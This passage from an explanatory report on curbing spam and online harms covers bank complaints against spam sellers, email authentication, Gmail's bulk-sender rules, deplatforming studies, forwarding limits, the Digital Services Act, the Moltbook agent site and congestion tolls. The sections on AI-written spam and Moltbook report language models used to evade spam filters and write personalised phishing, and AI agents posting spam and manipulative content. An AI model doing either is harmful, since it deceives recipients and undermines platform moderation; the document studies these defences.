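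| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. This was expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky customer's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that had to leave could lose over $1 million. But pharmacies were no more likely to stop selling after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, at 38%, although that figure represents only six accounts.

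Other evidence supports the result for software. From November 2011, one large software company complained about all the sellers and pursued each new account they opened. A participant in a Russian-language trade forum wrote that the business was coming to an end, and a week later that all the programs had closed. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and that market was larger and more profitable.

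The surviving sellers adapted in several ways. Only a brand's owner could complain about copies, so two software sellers kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study.

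Sellers also tried to detect test purchases by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents. They lost real customers this way, and one advertiser said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. By 2016, according to McCoy's talk *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, illicit payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

The complaints were a form of culprit-finding, but they worked better than blocking computers because bank accounts were hard to replace. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. Lawful businesses probably bore some of the burden, because in 2011 Visa classified all online pharmacies as high-risk and tightened its requirements for the banks that served them. McCoy and colleagues measured the effect on sellers, not the volume of spam, so it's unclear how much less spam people received.

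### Verifying the sender's domain

Bank accounts identify the seller, but a mail provider needs to identify the sender before it delivers a message. Three technical standards now let providers identify the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign.

Under SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its email, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner publishes. This check also detects changes made to the signed parts of the message in transit.

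A forged email can pass both SPF and DKIM, because neither checks the "From" address that the reader sees. Suppose a fraudster sends a message that appears to come from your bank. He puts his own domain in the hidden return address, which SPF checks, and signs the message with his own key. Both checks pass, but they verify his domain, while you see only the bank's. DMARC requires the visible domain to match one that SPF or DKIM has verified, so this message would fail. It also lets the bank publish what should happen to messages that fail, such as rejecting them or putting them in the spam folder.

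These standards are useful only when domain owners adopt them, and many haven't. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found that 56.5% of the 12 million domains it scanned used SPF. Authentication also doesn't show that a message is wanted, because a spammer can buy a domain, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check.

Once email authentication has verified a sender's domain, that domain can acquire a reputation. Providers can then hold spam complaints against the right domain, whereas without verification they might block a company whose name someone else had forged. Authentication is thus a system-level rule that makes culprits easier to find. A spammer can still buy another domain, but the new one has no history of good behaviour.

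### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

In October 2023 Google announced rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Yahoo adopted similar rules. Senders have to use all three standards, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. The spam rate is based on how often recipients report messages as spam, so 0.3% means 15 reports for every 5,000 messages.

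Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains how the company applies the rules. Google counts all messages from the same main domain together, so a sender can't stay under the 5,000-message threshold by splitting them between subdomains. Anyone who reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. A sender whose spam rate exceeds 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that limit for seven consecutive days. The authentication requirement is quite lenient, since a domain can meet the DMARC rule with a policy of taking no action against messages that fail authentication.

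Google and Yahoo introduced the rules gradually. MediaPost reported that Google would begin in April 2024 to reject some of the messages that broke them. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. AutoSPF, an email authentication company, also lists Microsoft among the providers moving towards stricter enforcement.

The measured effect on authentication is large. According to figures Google released in October 2024, reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% reduction, and the number of bulk senders following good security practices rose by 50%. If the first two figures cover the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still got through. An earlier requirement that all senders use some form of authentication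 had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

But these figures count unauthenticated messages, not spam. They improve when any sender sets up DKIM, whether it is a legitimate newsletter or a spammer. The closest thing to a result for harmful email is in Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, which says users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits new security features, including a language model that blocks 20% more spam than before. The sender rules also took effect that year, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the rules and how much from better filters.

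The burden fell mostly on legitimate senders, who had to change their systems. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders did not know about the new requirements, though many of these probably sent too little email for the bulk rules to apply. Unlike proof-of-work, authentication adds almost no work per message once it is in place, so a business that sends a lot of wanted email has little more to do than one that sends less.

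The rules also depended on the size of Google and Yahoo. Gmail has over 2.5 billion users, according to tech360.tv, so few businesses can risk having it reject their email. Google and Yahoo could therefore impose a standard on much of the email network after voluntary adoption had fallen short. Other providers benefit too, because the authentication a domain sets up for Gmail works everywhere.

### AI-written spam

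A study by Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that about half of all spam was AI-generated by 2025, though nobody can know for certain how a spammer wrote a message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes these emails as more formal and more grammatical than human-written ones. Attackers also seem to use AI to test which wordings get past filters and attract the most clicks. The study's lead author told TechRepublic that attackers were mainly trying to evade filters and remove mistakes.

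Language models make two traditional signs of spam, bad grammar and repeated text, less reliable. A filter can't easily recognise a mass mailing if every copy is worded differently. According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), filters based on fixed rules and keywords become much less accurate when a language model has reworded the message.

AI also makes it easy to write to each person individually. In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* used web searches to gather information about each participant, then had a language model write a tailored email. People clicked on these almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails, whether a human or an AI had written the generic ones, so the increase came from the personal details rather than better writing.

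A higher response rate would also make postage less effective. If three times as many recipients bought something, advertisers could pay three times as much per message, and Laurie and Clayton's 43-second stamp would have to take over two minutes to deter them. Purchases may not rise as much as clicks, so the increase could be smaller, but any increase would add to the burden on honest senders.

Language models are useful to defenders too. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* tested two of them, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 AI-written variants. Both were good at detecting phishing without special training, although their performance changed when they also received technical details about the message. They had more trouble separating spam from legitimate email, because the difference is partly a matter of taste, and the same newsletter may be spam to one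 person and welcome to another.

The bulk-sender rules avoid this problem by relying on recipients' complaints. If a spammer has AI reword a message 5,000 times but sends every copy from one verified domain, all the complaints still count against that domain. This protection is weaker when the spammer spreads the messages over hundreds of new domains or sends them from a hacked account at a company with a good reputation.

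## Content moderation on social platforms

A social platform has more ways to act than an email provider, because the same company controls the accounts, the forums and the software that determines who sees each post. It can find culprits and remove their accounts, or change the rules for how everyone's posts spread. It can also close a whole community. The members can still post elsewhere on the platform, but those who broke no rules lose their forum too.

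### The people who share most of the false news

*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake-news sites, meaning sites that pose as news outlets but lack their editorial standards. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women. At most about 7% were bots. Three quarters of their tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand, which may be why Twitter's purges of fake accounts missed many supersharers.

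Although the few supersharers accounted for 80% of the links, they supplied about 24% of the fake news available to their average follower, so removing all of them would have left that follower with roughly three quarters of it. The researchers identified them from four months of completed records, whereas a platform would have to do so while the campaign was still going on. Even if it could, posting a link to a bad website may not break any rule.

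Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest limiting retweets as an alternative. Nobody would have to judge whether a story is true, and most users would never notice the limit, since the average voter in the study shared only 0.3 political links a day, compared with 15.9 for the average supersharer. But the heaviest sharers of news from legitimate sites averaged 5.0, so a strict limit would restrict many of them too.

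### The removals after 6 January 2021

Twitter suspended President Trump on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, and removed about 70,000 other accounts around the same time. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, published in Nature, using data on more than 500,000 users from June 2020 to February 2021. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, describe a sharp drop in the percentage of tweets that linked to misinformation. Followers of the removed accounts also shared less of it. Some users left Twitter without being removed, and the number of people in the sample who shared QAnon conspiracy theories fell from about 650 to 200 within two weeks.

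The study could not establish how much of the drop came from the removals. Some users may have stopped sharing claims of election fraud because the violence shocked them, or because there was less reason to share them once Joe Biden took office. Comparing followers of the removed accounts with other users doesn't fully solve this problem, since the events probably affected the followers most. Misinformation may also have moved to other platforms such as Telegram or Gab.

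Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tried to separate the effects of the removals from those of the news by comparing Twitter users with similar users on Reddit. Right after the removals, the Twitter users shared news from more partisan sources, a shift about as large as the gap between the Washington Post and HuffPost. Over the following year they drifted back towards the centre. The Reddit users became less extreme immediately and showed no later trend. But only 1,335 of the 1,778 Twitter accounts were still active at the end, and conservatives were more likely to have gone, so departures may explain part of the drift.

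A longer study is less favourable to removal. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined over 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. Twitter began deleting false claims about vaccines in December 2020, and in March 2021 it started banning accounts after five strikes. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics then produced a smaller share of the tweets than earlier trends predicted. But under the five-strikes rule, their tweets got 40% more retweets per follower than predicted. The share of tweets from all sceptical communities also rose, from about 25% to 60% by the end of 2022.

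Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to Twitter's design. Anyone can retweet anyone, so when one account disappears, people in neighbouring communities can pass on the same material. The figures show that a drop in the targets' activity is a poor measure of success for the whole platform. They don't prove that the policy backfired, because supporters of vaccination may have lost interest in the subject after getting vaccinated.

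### Closing forums on Reddit

In 2015 Reddit adopted a policy of banning forums whose members used them to harass people while the moderators did nothing, as *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) explains. It closed several, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. The ban could have reduced the abuse or just moved it to other forums. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues used more than 100 million posts and comments to test which happened. They compiled a list of hateful words typical of the two forums, then counted how often former members used them elsewhere on Reddit.

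More of these members than expected stopped using their accounts, and those who stayed used at least 80% less of this language. It did not increase significantly in the forums they moved to. One reason may be that Reddit kept enforcing the ban. When former members of r/fatpeoplehate created replacement forums, Reddit quickly closed those too, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021). This is good evidence that the language didn't just move elsewhere on Reddit, but a fixed word list would miss new slang, and the data don't cover what people did after leaving the site.

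*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. In 2019, after Reddit restricted r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, its moderators set up a backup website, which they advertised to members before Reddit banned the forum in 2020. The founder of r/Incels, a forum known for its hostility to women, built a new site when Reddit closed the forum in 2017. Both communities became smaller and less active after moving, but the users who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. Their departure benefits people who would meet them only on Reddit, but it may not benefit the people they target elsewhere.

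Similarly, while the fringe platform Parler was offline in early 2021, rivals such as Gab and Rumble grew and total activity on fringe platforms increased. Bans on individual celebrities, by contrast, seem to reduce the attention they get overall. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures* reports that a year after 165 bans on 101 influencers, public interest in them was 64% lower by Google searches and 43% lower by Wikipedia page views. Both measures include interest in the influencers wherever they had gone. An influencer depends on a large casual audience, which is unlikely to follow them to an obscure website, whereas a close community can move together.

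The effect of a ban also depends on the type of community. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) examined 15 banned Reddit forums and found that bans affected users of white supremacist and fascist forums most, while users of dark-humour forums barely changed their behaviour. The two forums that Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied may therefore have been unusually good candidates for closure.

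### Slowing everyone down

WhatsApp couldn't rely on finding culprits, because it encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. In 2018, after false rumours about child kidnappers led to mob killings in India, it stopped Indian users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. It extended this limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, it limited users to forwarding a message to one chat at a time if the message had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards.

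A low forwarding limit can have a large effect because it applies each time a message is passed on. If every recipient forwards a message once to 20 chats, the fifth round produces 3.2 million copies. With a limit of five chats, it produces 3,125. Real users can forward the message again to another five chats, so the limit makes mass forwarding slower and more tedious but doesn't prevent it. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo and colleagues, 2019) concluded from simulations that limits could delay the spread considerably but would not stop highly viral content.

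WhatsApp reported that the 2020 rule reduced the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. This figure may overstate the rule's effect, because a user who copies the text into a new message resets the count. The limit also slows accurate health advice as much as rumours. India's government also wanted to find culprits, and in 2021 it issued rules requiring large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message on official demand. WhatsApp challenged the requirement in court, arguing that to trace a few senders it would have to break encryption for all users.

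Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, built a model from 10.5 million Twitter posts about false or misleading stories during the 2020 election. It predicts the number of posts about a story in the next five minutes as exp(α + βv), where v is the story's current virality, and α and β are constants fitted to each story. Each time people post, v rises by the logarithm of their total number of followers, and it fades with time. The researchers then changed the model to represent different measures, so they could compare them using the same data.

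| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Stop all posts about a story after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Stop all posts about a story after four hours | 56% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45% |
| Prompt users to think, so that they share 10% less | 26% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 13% |
| Modest combination | 53% |

The modest combination slows only 5% of stories and removes a fifth of those. It also includes the prompt, earlier account removals, and a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that banning accounts on its own had a large effect only if the rule covered accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers, which would remove tens of thousands of people.

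The circuit breaker in the third row of the table looks surprisingly powerful, partly because v is in the exponent, so a 10% cut in v reduces posts by much more than 10%. If α is 0 and βv is 5, the model predicts 148 posts. Cutting v by 10% lowers this to 90, a fall of 39%, before any further effect on later posts. A platform that shows a story to 10% fewer people should not expect the same result. The model also assumes that users don't adapt, for instance by posting screenshots, and nobody has tested the combination on a real platform.

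### Judging posts or judging the system

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks debates about moderation focus too much on individual posts. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticises the common picture of a platform as a court that applies speech rules to one case at a time and corrects its errors on appeal. Platforms make far too many decisions for this to work, and software makes most of them. Earlier choices about what the software looks for, how many moderators speak each language and which posts the feed promotes affect far more speech than any ruling on appeal.

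Suppose a platform makes 10 million decisions a day and 1% are wrong. If 2% of the people affected by those errors appeal and all of them win, the platform corrects 2,000 mistakes and leaves 98,000. Lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 10,000 mistakes a day. The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, so their cases may give a misleading picture of the errors. Douek wants regulators to require annual moderation plans, outside audits and a separation between the staff who enforce the rules and those who look after the company's business or political interests.

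Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that this contrast was overdrawn, because earlier researchers had also studied moderation as a system. A further objection is that a lower overall error rate does not help a shopkeeper who has lost the account she sells through. The Santa Clara Principles, standards that academics and civil-society groups first published in 2018, therefore call for platforms to tell users which rule they broke and give them a meaningful chance to appeal.

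Appeals can also reveal faults in the system. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed this for health awareness. The case reached the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta. Meta then improved its software's ability to recognise such posts from the text in the image. Reason makes a similar point about hospitals, which learn about their weaknesses from reports of particular errors. Appeals only help in this way if somebody uses the individual case to correct the general fault, as Douek would want.

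### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024, requires both approaches. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must tell the user why. All but the smallest companies must also offer a free complaints procedure in which a decision can't be left to software alone. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. The Act also makes some culprit-finding compulsory, since platforms must warn and then temporarily suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content.

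Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their design, feeds and moderation contribute to systemic risks, including risks to elections, public health, children and freedom of expression. They must then reduce those risks, for example by changing the feed, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

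In a case like the one from Brazil, the complaints procedure could get the post restored, while the platform should use its risk assessment to check how often the software makes the same mistake. The duty to assess risks matters most when there is no bad post to remove. If a feed shows a 14-year-old hundreds of dieting videos, each video may be lawful and harmless by itself. The platform still has to consider their combined effect, even though nobody has broken a rule.

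The weakness of the systemic duty is that platforms assess their own risks, and the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter), for more specific failings, including a misleading verification badge and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

### Changing the feed for simulated users

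Outside researchers can rarely change the rules of a real platform, so some have built small platforms with language models as users. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave 500 simulated users profiles based on an American election survey. Most of the users ran on GPT-4o-mini. All of them could post about news, repost and follow one another. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't follow.

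Familiar problems appeared even on this simple platform. About 92% of follows stayed within one political side, which corresponds to a separation score of −0.84 on a scale where −1 means that users follow only their own side and 0 means an even split. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more influence, with a correlation of about 0.1.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that applied to everyone. Showing the five outside posts chronologically instead of by popularity cut the largest following from 203 to 56 users, but it didn't reduce political separation and it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. Promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning weakened that link and lowered the share of follows between users on the same side to about 87%, but it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Making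 popular posts less prominent spread attention more evenly without affecting the political measures. Showing more posts from the other side, hiding profiles and hiding follower counts each had little effect.

The researchers describe these as extreme versions of each change and treat the effects as upper limits. Those limits are doubtful for the four changes to the feed, because they affected only half of what each user saw. A platform that also reordered posts from followed accounts might see larger effects.

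*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, had a more encouraging result for a narrower goal. In its simulation, which exposed 13,835 agents to real posts from X, moving verified news towards the top of the feed increased engagement with it more than adding extra news or attributing it to celebrities did. Changing what agents click on may be much easier than changing whom they follow and who becomes influential.

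### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. These agents regularly download a checklist from Moltbook and carry it out, so the site's operator can change their habits by editing a file, which no platform for humans can do.

Some of the early trouble came from a few accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) linked two spam campaigns on 31 January, which produced 7,179 hostile, manipulative or deceptive posts, to two accounts. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), 0.8% of posts received about half of the comments collected because small numbers of automated accounts had flooded them. Banning such accounts could help for a while, but *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cautions that one person may control several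 agents and that some "agents" may be humans in disguise.

Most of the clutter came from a large number of agents that each posted a little. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts from the first two months were short commands for creating or claiming cryptocurrency tokens. Outside developers had introduced the scheme, and about 116,000 agents took part, posting roughly 12 commands each. Removing any one agent would have made no noticeable difference, but software could easily recognise the commands by their fixed format.

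Moltbook did delete many of the spam posts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared downloads from 9 and 16 February and found that 57,093 posts had disappeared, 87% of which contained typical spam words. Among posts from 7 to 9 February, the deletions reduced the share of spam from 62.6% to 1.0%. But the conversation did not recover. Posts received an average of 31.7 comments in the first 11 days and only 1.7 in the week after the crisis, though the novelty may also have worn off. The downloads were also far from complete. They included 57,113 posts from 9 February, while Ayan counted 371,221 for the same day.

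*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of the site's instructions to date six rule changes and compared activity before and after each one.

| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
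| 8 February | First-day limit of three posts, 20 comments and one new community | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the main forum | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post appears, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%; spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist that discourages routine posting | Posts fell by 48% |

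Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work on agents and gentle guidance doesn't, but their numbers support this less well than it seems. After 8 February, new agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the supposed limit of three. Their average for all other first-day actions combined fell from about 29 to 0.4, although the rule allowed 20 comments. A better explanation is that a different kind of agent had arrived. On 9 February, 73,750 agents posted for the first time, and 96% of that day's posts were token commands, from agents with little reason to comment.

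The rule of 14 February has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts in the main forum fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posting must have dropped by about 80%. That drop alone would have cut cryptocurrency posts to about 4,700 a day. Their share fell further, to 15.1% by late February, then jumped to 53.1% after the changes of 25 February.

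The puzzle is a scrambled arithmetic problem that an agent has five minutes to solve, and ten failures lead to suspension, according to the instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). It can stop a crude script, but a capable language model solves it at almost no cost, so it neither makes bulk posting expensive nor proves who owns the agent. The puzzle may have been in use before 25 February, since *When Agents Talk* dates it to early February. Its effect therefore can't be inferred from the rise in spam, especially as Moltbook loosened its rules on following at the same time.

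The March change is the most interesting because new instructions alone brought a large drop in posting, although the data cover only a few days afterwards. Moltbook had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, with little effect. When it added this to the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%. Agents seem to follow an instruction more readily when it is a step in their routine. But a spammer who posts through his own script doesn't have to read the checklist, so this kind of rule mainly restrains agents that already follow instructions.

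## Congestion charges, and charging a group when no one's share can be measured

A traffic jam can form without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose 1,000 drivers use the same road at eight in the morning. They all have licences and keep to the speed limit, yet together they turn a ten-minute trip into a twenty-minute one. If any one of them stays at home, the other 999 will hardly notice, so the city can't fix the jam by finding a culprit.

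A corrective charge lets drivers decide which trips are worth paying for. A city could instead ban half the cars each day by number plate, but that would stop some urgent trips and allow some trivial ones. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed corrective charges in 1920, and William Vickrey later applied the idea to roads.

### The cost of one more driver

Suppose a trip takes T(x) = 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars use the road. With 1,000 cars, it takes 20 minutes. One more car adds a hundredth of a minute to everyone's trip, which comes to 10 minutes of delay across 1,000 drivers. If a minute is worth $0.50, the extra driver costs the others $5. She already considers her own 20 minutes when deciding whether to drive, and a $5 toll would make her consider the delay she causes others too.

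But $5 is the right toll only if 1,000 cars keep using the road, and the toll itself will put some drivers off. If 100 drivers give up for every $1.50 added to the cost of a trip, counting both time and toll, a $5 toll would leave 750 cars. One more driver would then delay the others by a total of only 7.5 minutes, worth $3.75, so the toll deters some people whose trips are worth more than the delay they would cause. The right toll is $4. It leaves 800 cars, at which point one more driver causes eight minutes of delay, worth $4. A city that doesn't know how drivers will respond has to find the right toll by adjusting it and counting the traffic.

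The trip now takes 18 minutes. Each remaining driver saves $1 worth of time and pays $4, so the 800 drivers lose a total of $2,400. The 200 who gave up the trip lose about $300 in total, because it was worth a little more to them than the old cost. The city collects $3,200. The overall gain is $500, but the drivers as a group gain only if the city spends the money on something they value.

To bill car owners, a city has to identify every car, usually with cameras or electronic tags, but it doesn't have to establish who caused a jam. An owner owes the same amount whether the road was clear or blocked that morning, so there is no decisive error to find and little to dispute. A platform could charge AI agents the same way for each transaction or each page they crawl, as long as every agent had an account that someone paid for.

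### London and Stockholm

In February 2003, London introduced a £5 daily charge for driving in its centre. Transport for London, which runs the scheme, found that 18% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year and that delays fell by about 30%. By 2007 delays had returned to their old level, although traffic entering the zone was still about 16% lower than before the charge. Transport for London attributed the renewed delays to roadworks and to its decision to give more street space to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Delays would presumably have been worse without the charge, but comparing only the delays before and after would make it look ineffective.

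London's congestion charge took in £268 million in the 2007–08 financial year, and nearly half of that, £131 million, went on running the scheme. The law required London to spend the remainder on transport, and most of it went to buses.

Stockholm produced better evidence because it switched its charge on, off and on again. From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a line around the inner city. Traffic across the line fell by roughly 20%, according to research reviewed in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026). Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended, and traffic fell again when the charge became permanent in August 2007. An unrelated change, such as a rise in fuel prices, would be unlikely to match all three dates. Traffic rose slightly on the Essinge bypass, a motorway that was still free,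 but much less than critics had feared.

Support for the charge among Stockholm's residents rose from 36% before it began to 66% a year later. The city's voters narrowly approved it in a referendum in September 2006, but most voters in the neighbouring towns that held their own ballots opposed it. The charge raised several hundred million kronor a year, which the national government committed to new roads around Stockholm.

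### New York's toll

New York has charged cars to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since 5 January 2025. A car with an electronic tag pays $9 once a day at peak times and $2.25 overnight. Trucks pay up to $21.60. Two highways along the edges of the island are free. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's public transport, receives the revenue.

The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) compares most of its figures with the year before. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities and estimate what New York's traffic speeds would have been without the toll. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of public data, has the most recent counts.

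| Measure | Compared with | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering, January–October 2025 | Estimate based on earlier counts | −11% | MTA |
| Distance driven in the zone, January–September 2025 | Same months of 2024 | −7.1% | MTA |
| Weekday speed in the zone and on the free highways, January–October 2025 | Same months of 2024 | +4.0% | MTA |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone, January–October 2025 | Same months of 2024 | +23% | MTA |
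| Speed in the zone | Estimate based on other cities | +11% | Cook and colleagues |
| Weekday entries, March to mid-September 2026 | Same period of 2025 | −3.4% | SparkyData |

The first two figures are less certain than they look. Nobody counted every car before the toll, so the MTA started from counts on one Wednesday each October in 2022 and 2023 and adjusted them for other months and for weekends. The figure for distance is the average of estimates from two computer models, one a fall of under 4% and the other a fall of over 10%. The decline in 2026 is more reliable because the same cameras counted the cars in both years, and it suggests that drivers have not just got used to the toll.

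Cook and colleagues found a larger increase in speed than the MTA did partly because they estimated what speeds would have been without the toll, while the MTA compared speeds with those in 2024. If traffic was going to slow down anyway, a modest rise since 2024 could represent a larger gain from the toll. The two estimates also cover somewhat different roads, and removing a few cars can raise speeds much more on a road close to gridlock than on a clearer one.

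However, according to SparkyData, the city's indicator of yellow taxi speeds in the centre fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its public records. Taxis are only part of the traffic, and the figure doesn't show how slow they would have been without the toll. But, as in London, it shows that fewer cars crossing the boundary don't guarantee faster streets inside.

Drivers adapted to the toll schedule as well as to the toll. The peak rate starts at 5 a.m. on weekdays, and 4 to 5 a.m. was the only hour of the day when more vehicles entered than in earlier years. Entries fell most between 5 and 7 a.m. Models had predicted that some drivers would avoid paying by going north on one of the free highways, leaving it at East Houston Street and coming back south on the same highway, so the MTA charges for that detour too.

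### Roads outside the zone

A toll on part of a road network could move the jam elsewhere, because drivers may detour around the zone. But those who stop driving free up the roads that lead to it. Either effect could be larger. Of the economists surveyed before the toll began, 90% expected it to cut congestion in the zone substantially, but most were unsure what would happen just outside.

In New York the second effect seems to have been larger. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), an early version of the study by Cook and colleagues, grouped roads outside the zone by the share of their cars that had been heading into it before the toll. Speeds rose by 16% on roads where that share was over 80%, and by 4% where it was less than 20%. These figures cover only the first two months. For the same period, the study estimated that speeds inside the zone rose by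 15%, compared with the later figure of 11%. The 2026 version still finds faster traffic outside the zone.

The gains did not reach everyone. In the early study, speeds on Bronx roads fell by 2.5%, even though trips from the Bronx to the zone got faster. MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the toll's first anniversary, reported 7.4% less traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway, but that is a single road, and the figure measures traffic volume, not speed. The MTA also monitored three highways where planners had expected trouble. Only one had traffic rise by more than 5% in any peak hour, and trips took less than two and a half minutes longer on all three.

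Prajapati disagrees with most of this. He estimates that the toll cut traffic in the zone by about 42% and raised it by 25% on the East River bridges, which he interprets as drivers switching routes. The 42% estimate is nearly four times the official figure. It comes from comparing streets in the zone with nearby streets to the north, so any drivers who moved to those streets would exaggerate the fall. The 25% increase is hard to reconcile with the MTA's finding that morning traffic on these bridges got faster. The bridges also lead from Brooklyn into the toll zone, so drivers trying to avoid the toll would have little reason to switch to them. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, compared places close to the zone's boundary and found that ambulances responded faster, with little evidence of displacement to adjacent areas.

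The evidence on air pollution is mixed. The MTA's press release cites a Cornell University study that found 22% less fine-particle pollution in the zone, but the MTA's own report found no significant change around the region, and Cook and colleagues found little effect. The NYC Health Department was mainly concerned with whether traffic would carry pollution elsewhere. Its *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* found that air quality near major routes around the zone had not worsened, although one pollutant improved less than expected at one site.

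### Who pays

A flat toll takes a larger share of a cleaner's wages than of a banker's. An earlier revision of the study by Cook and colleagues estimated that people driving into the zone gained only if their time was worth more than $153 an hour. Few people earn that much, so by that estimate most drivers who paid the toll were worse off, like the drivers in the example above, unless they benefited from how the city spent the money.

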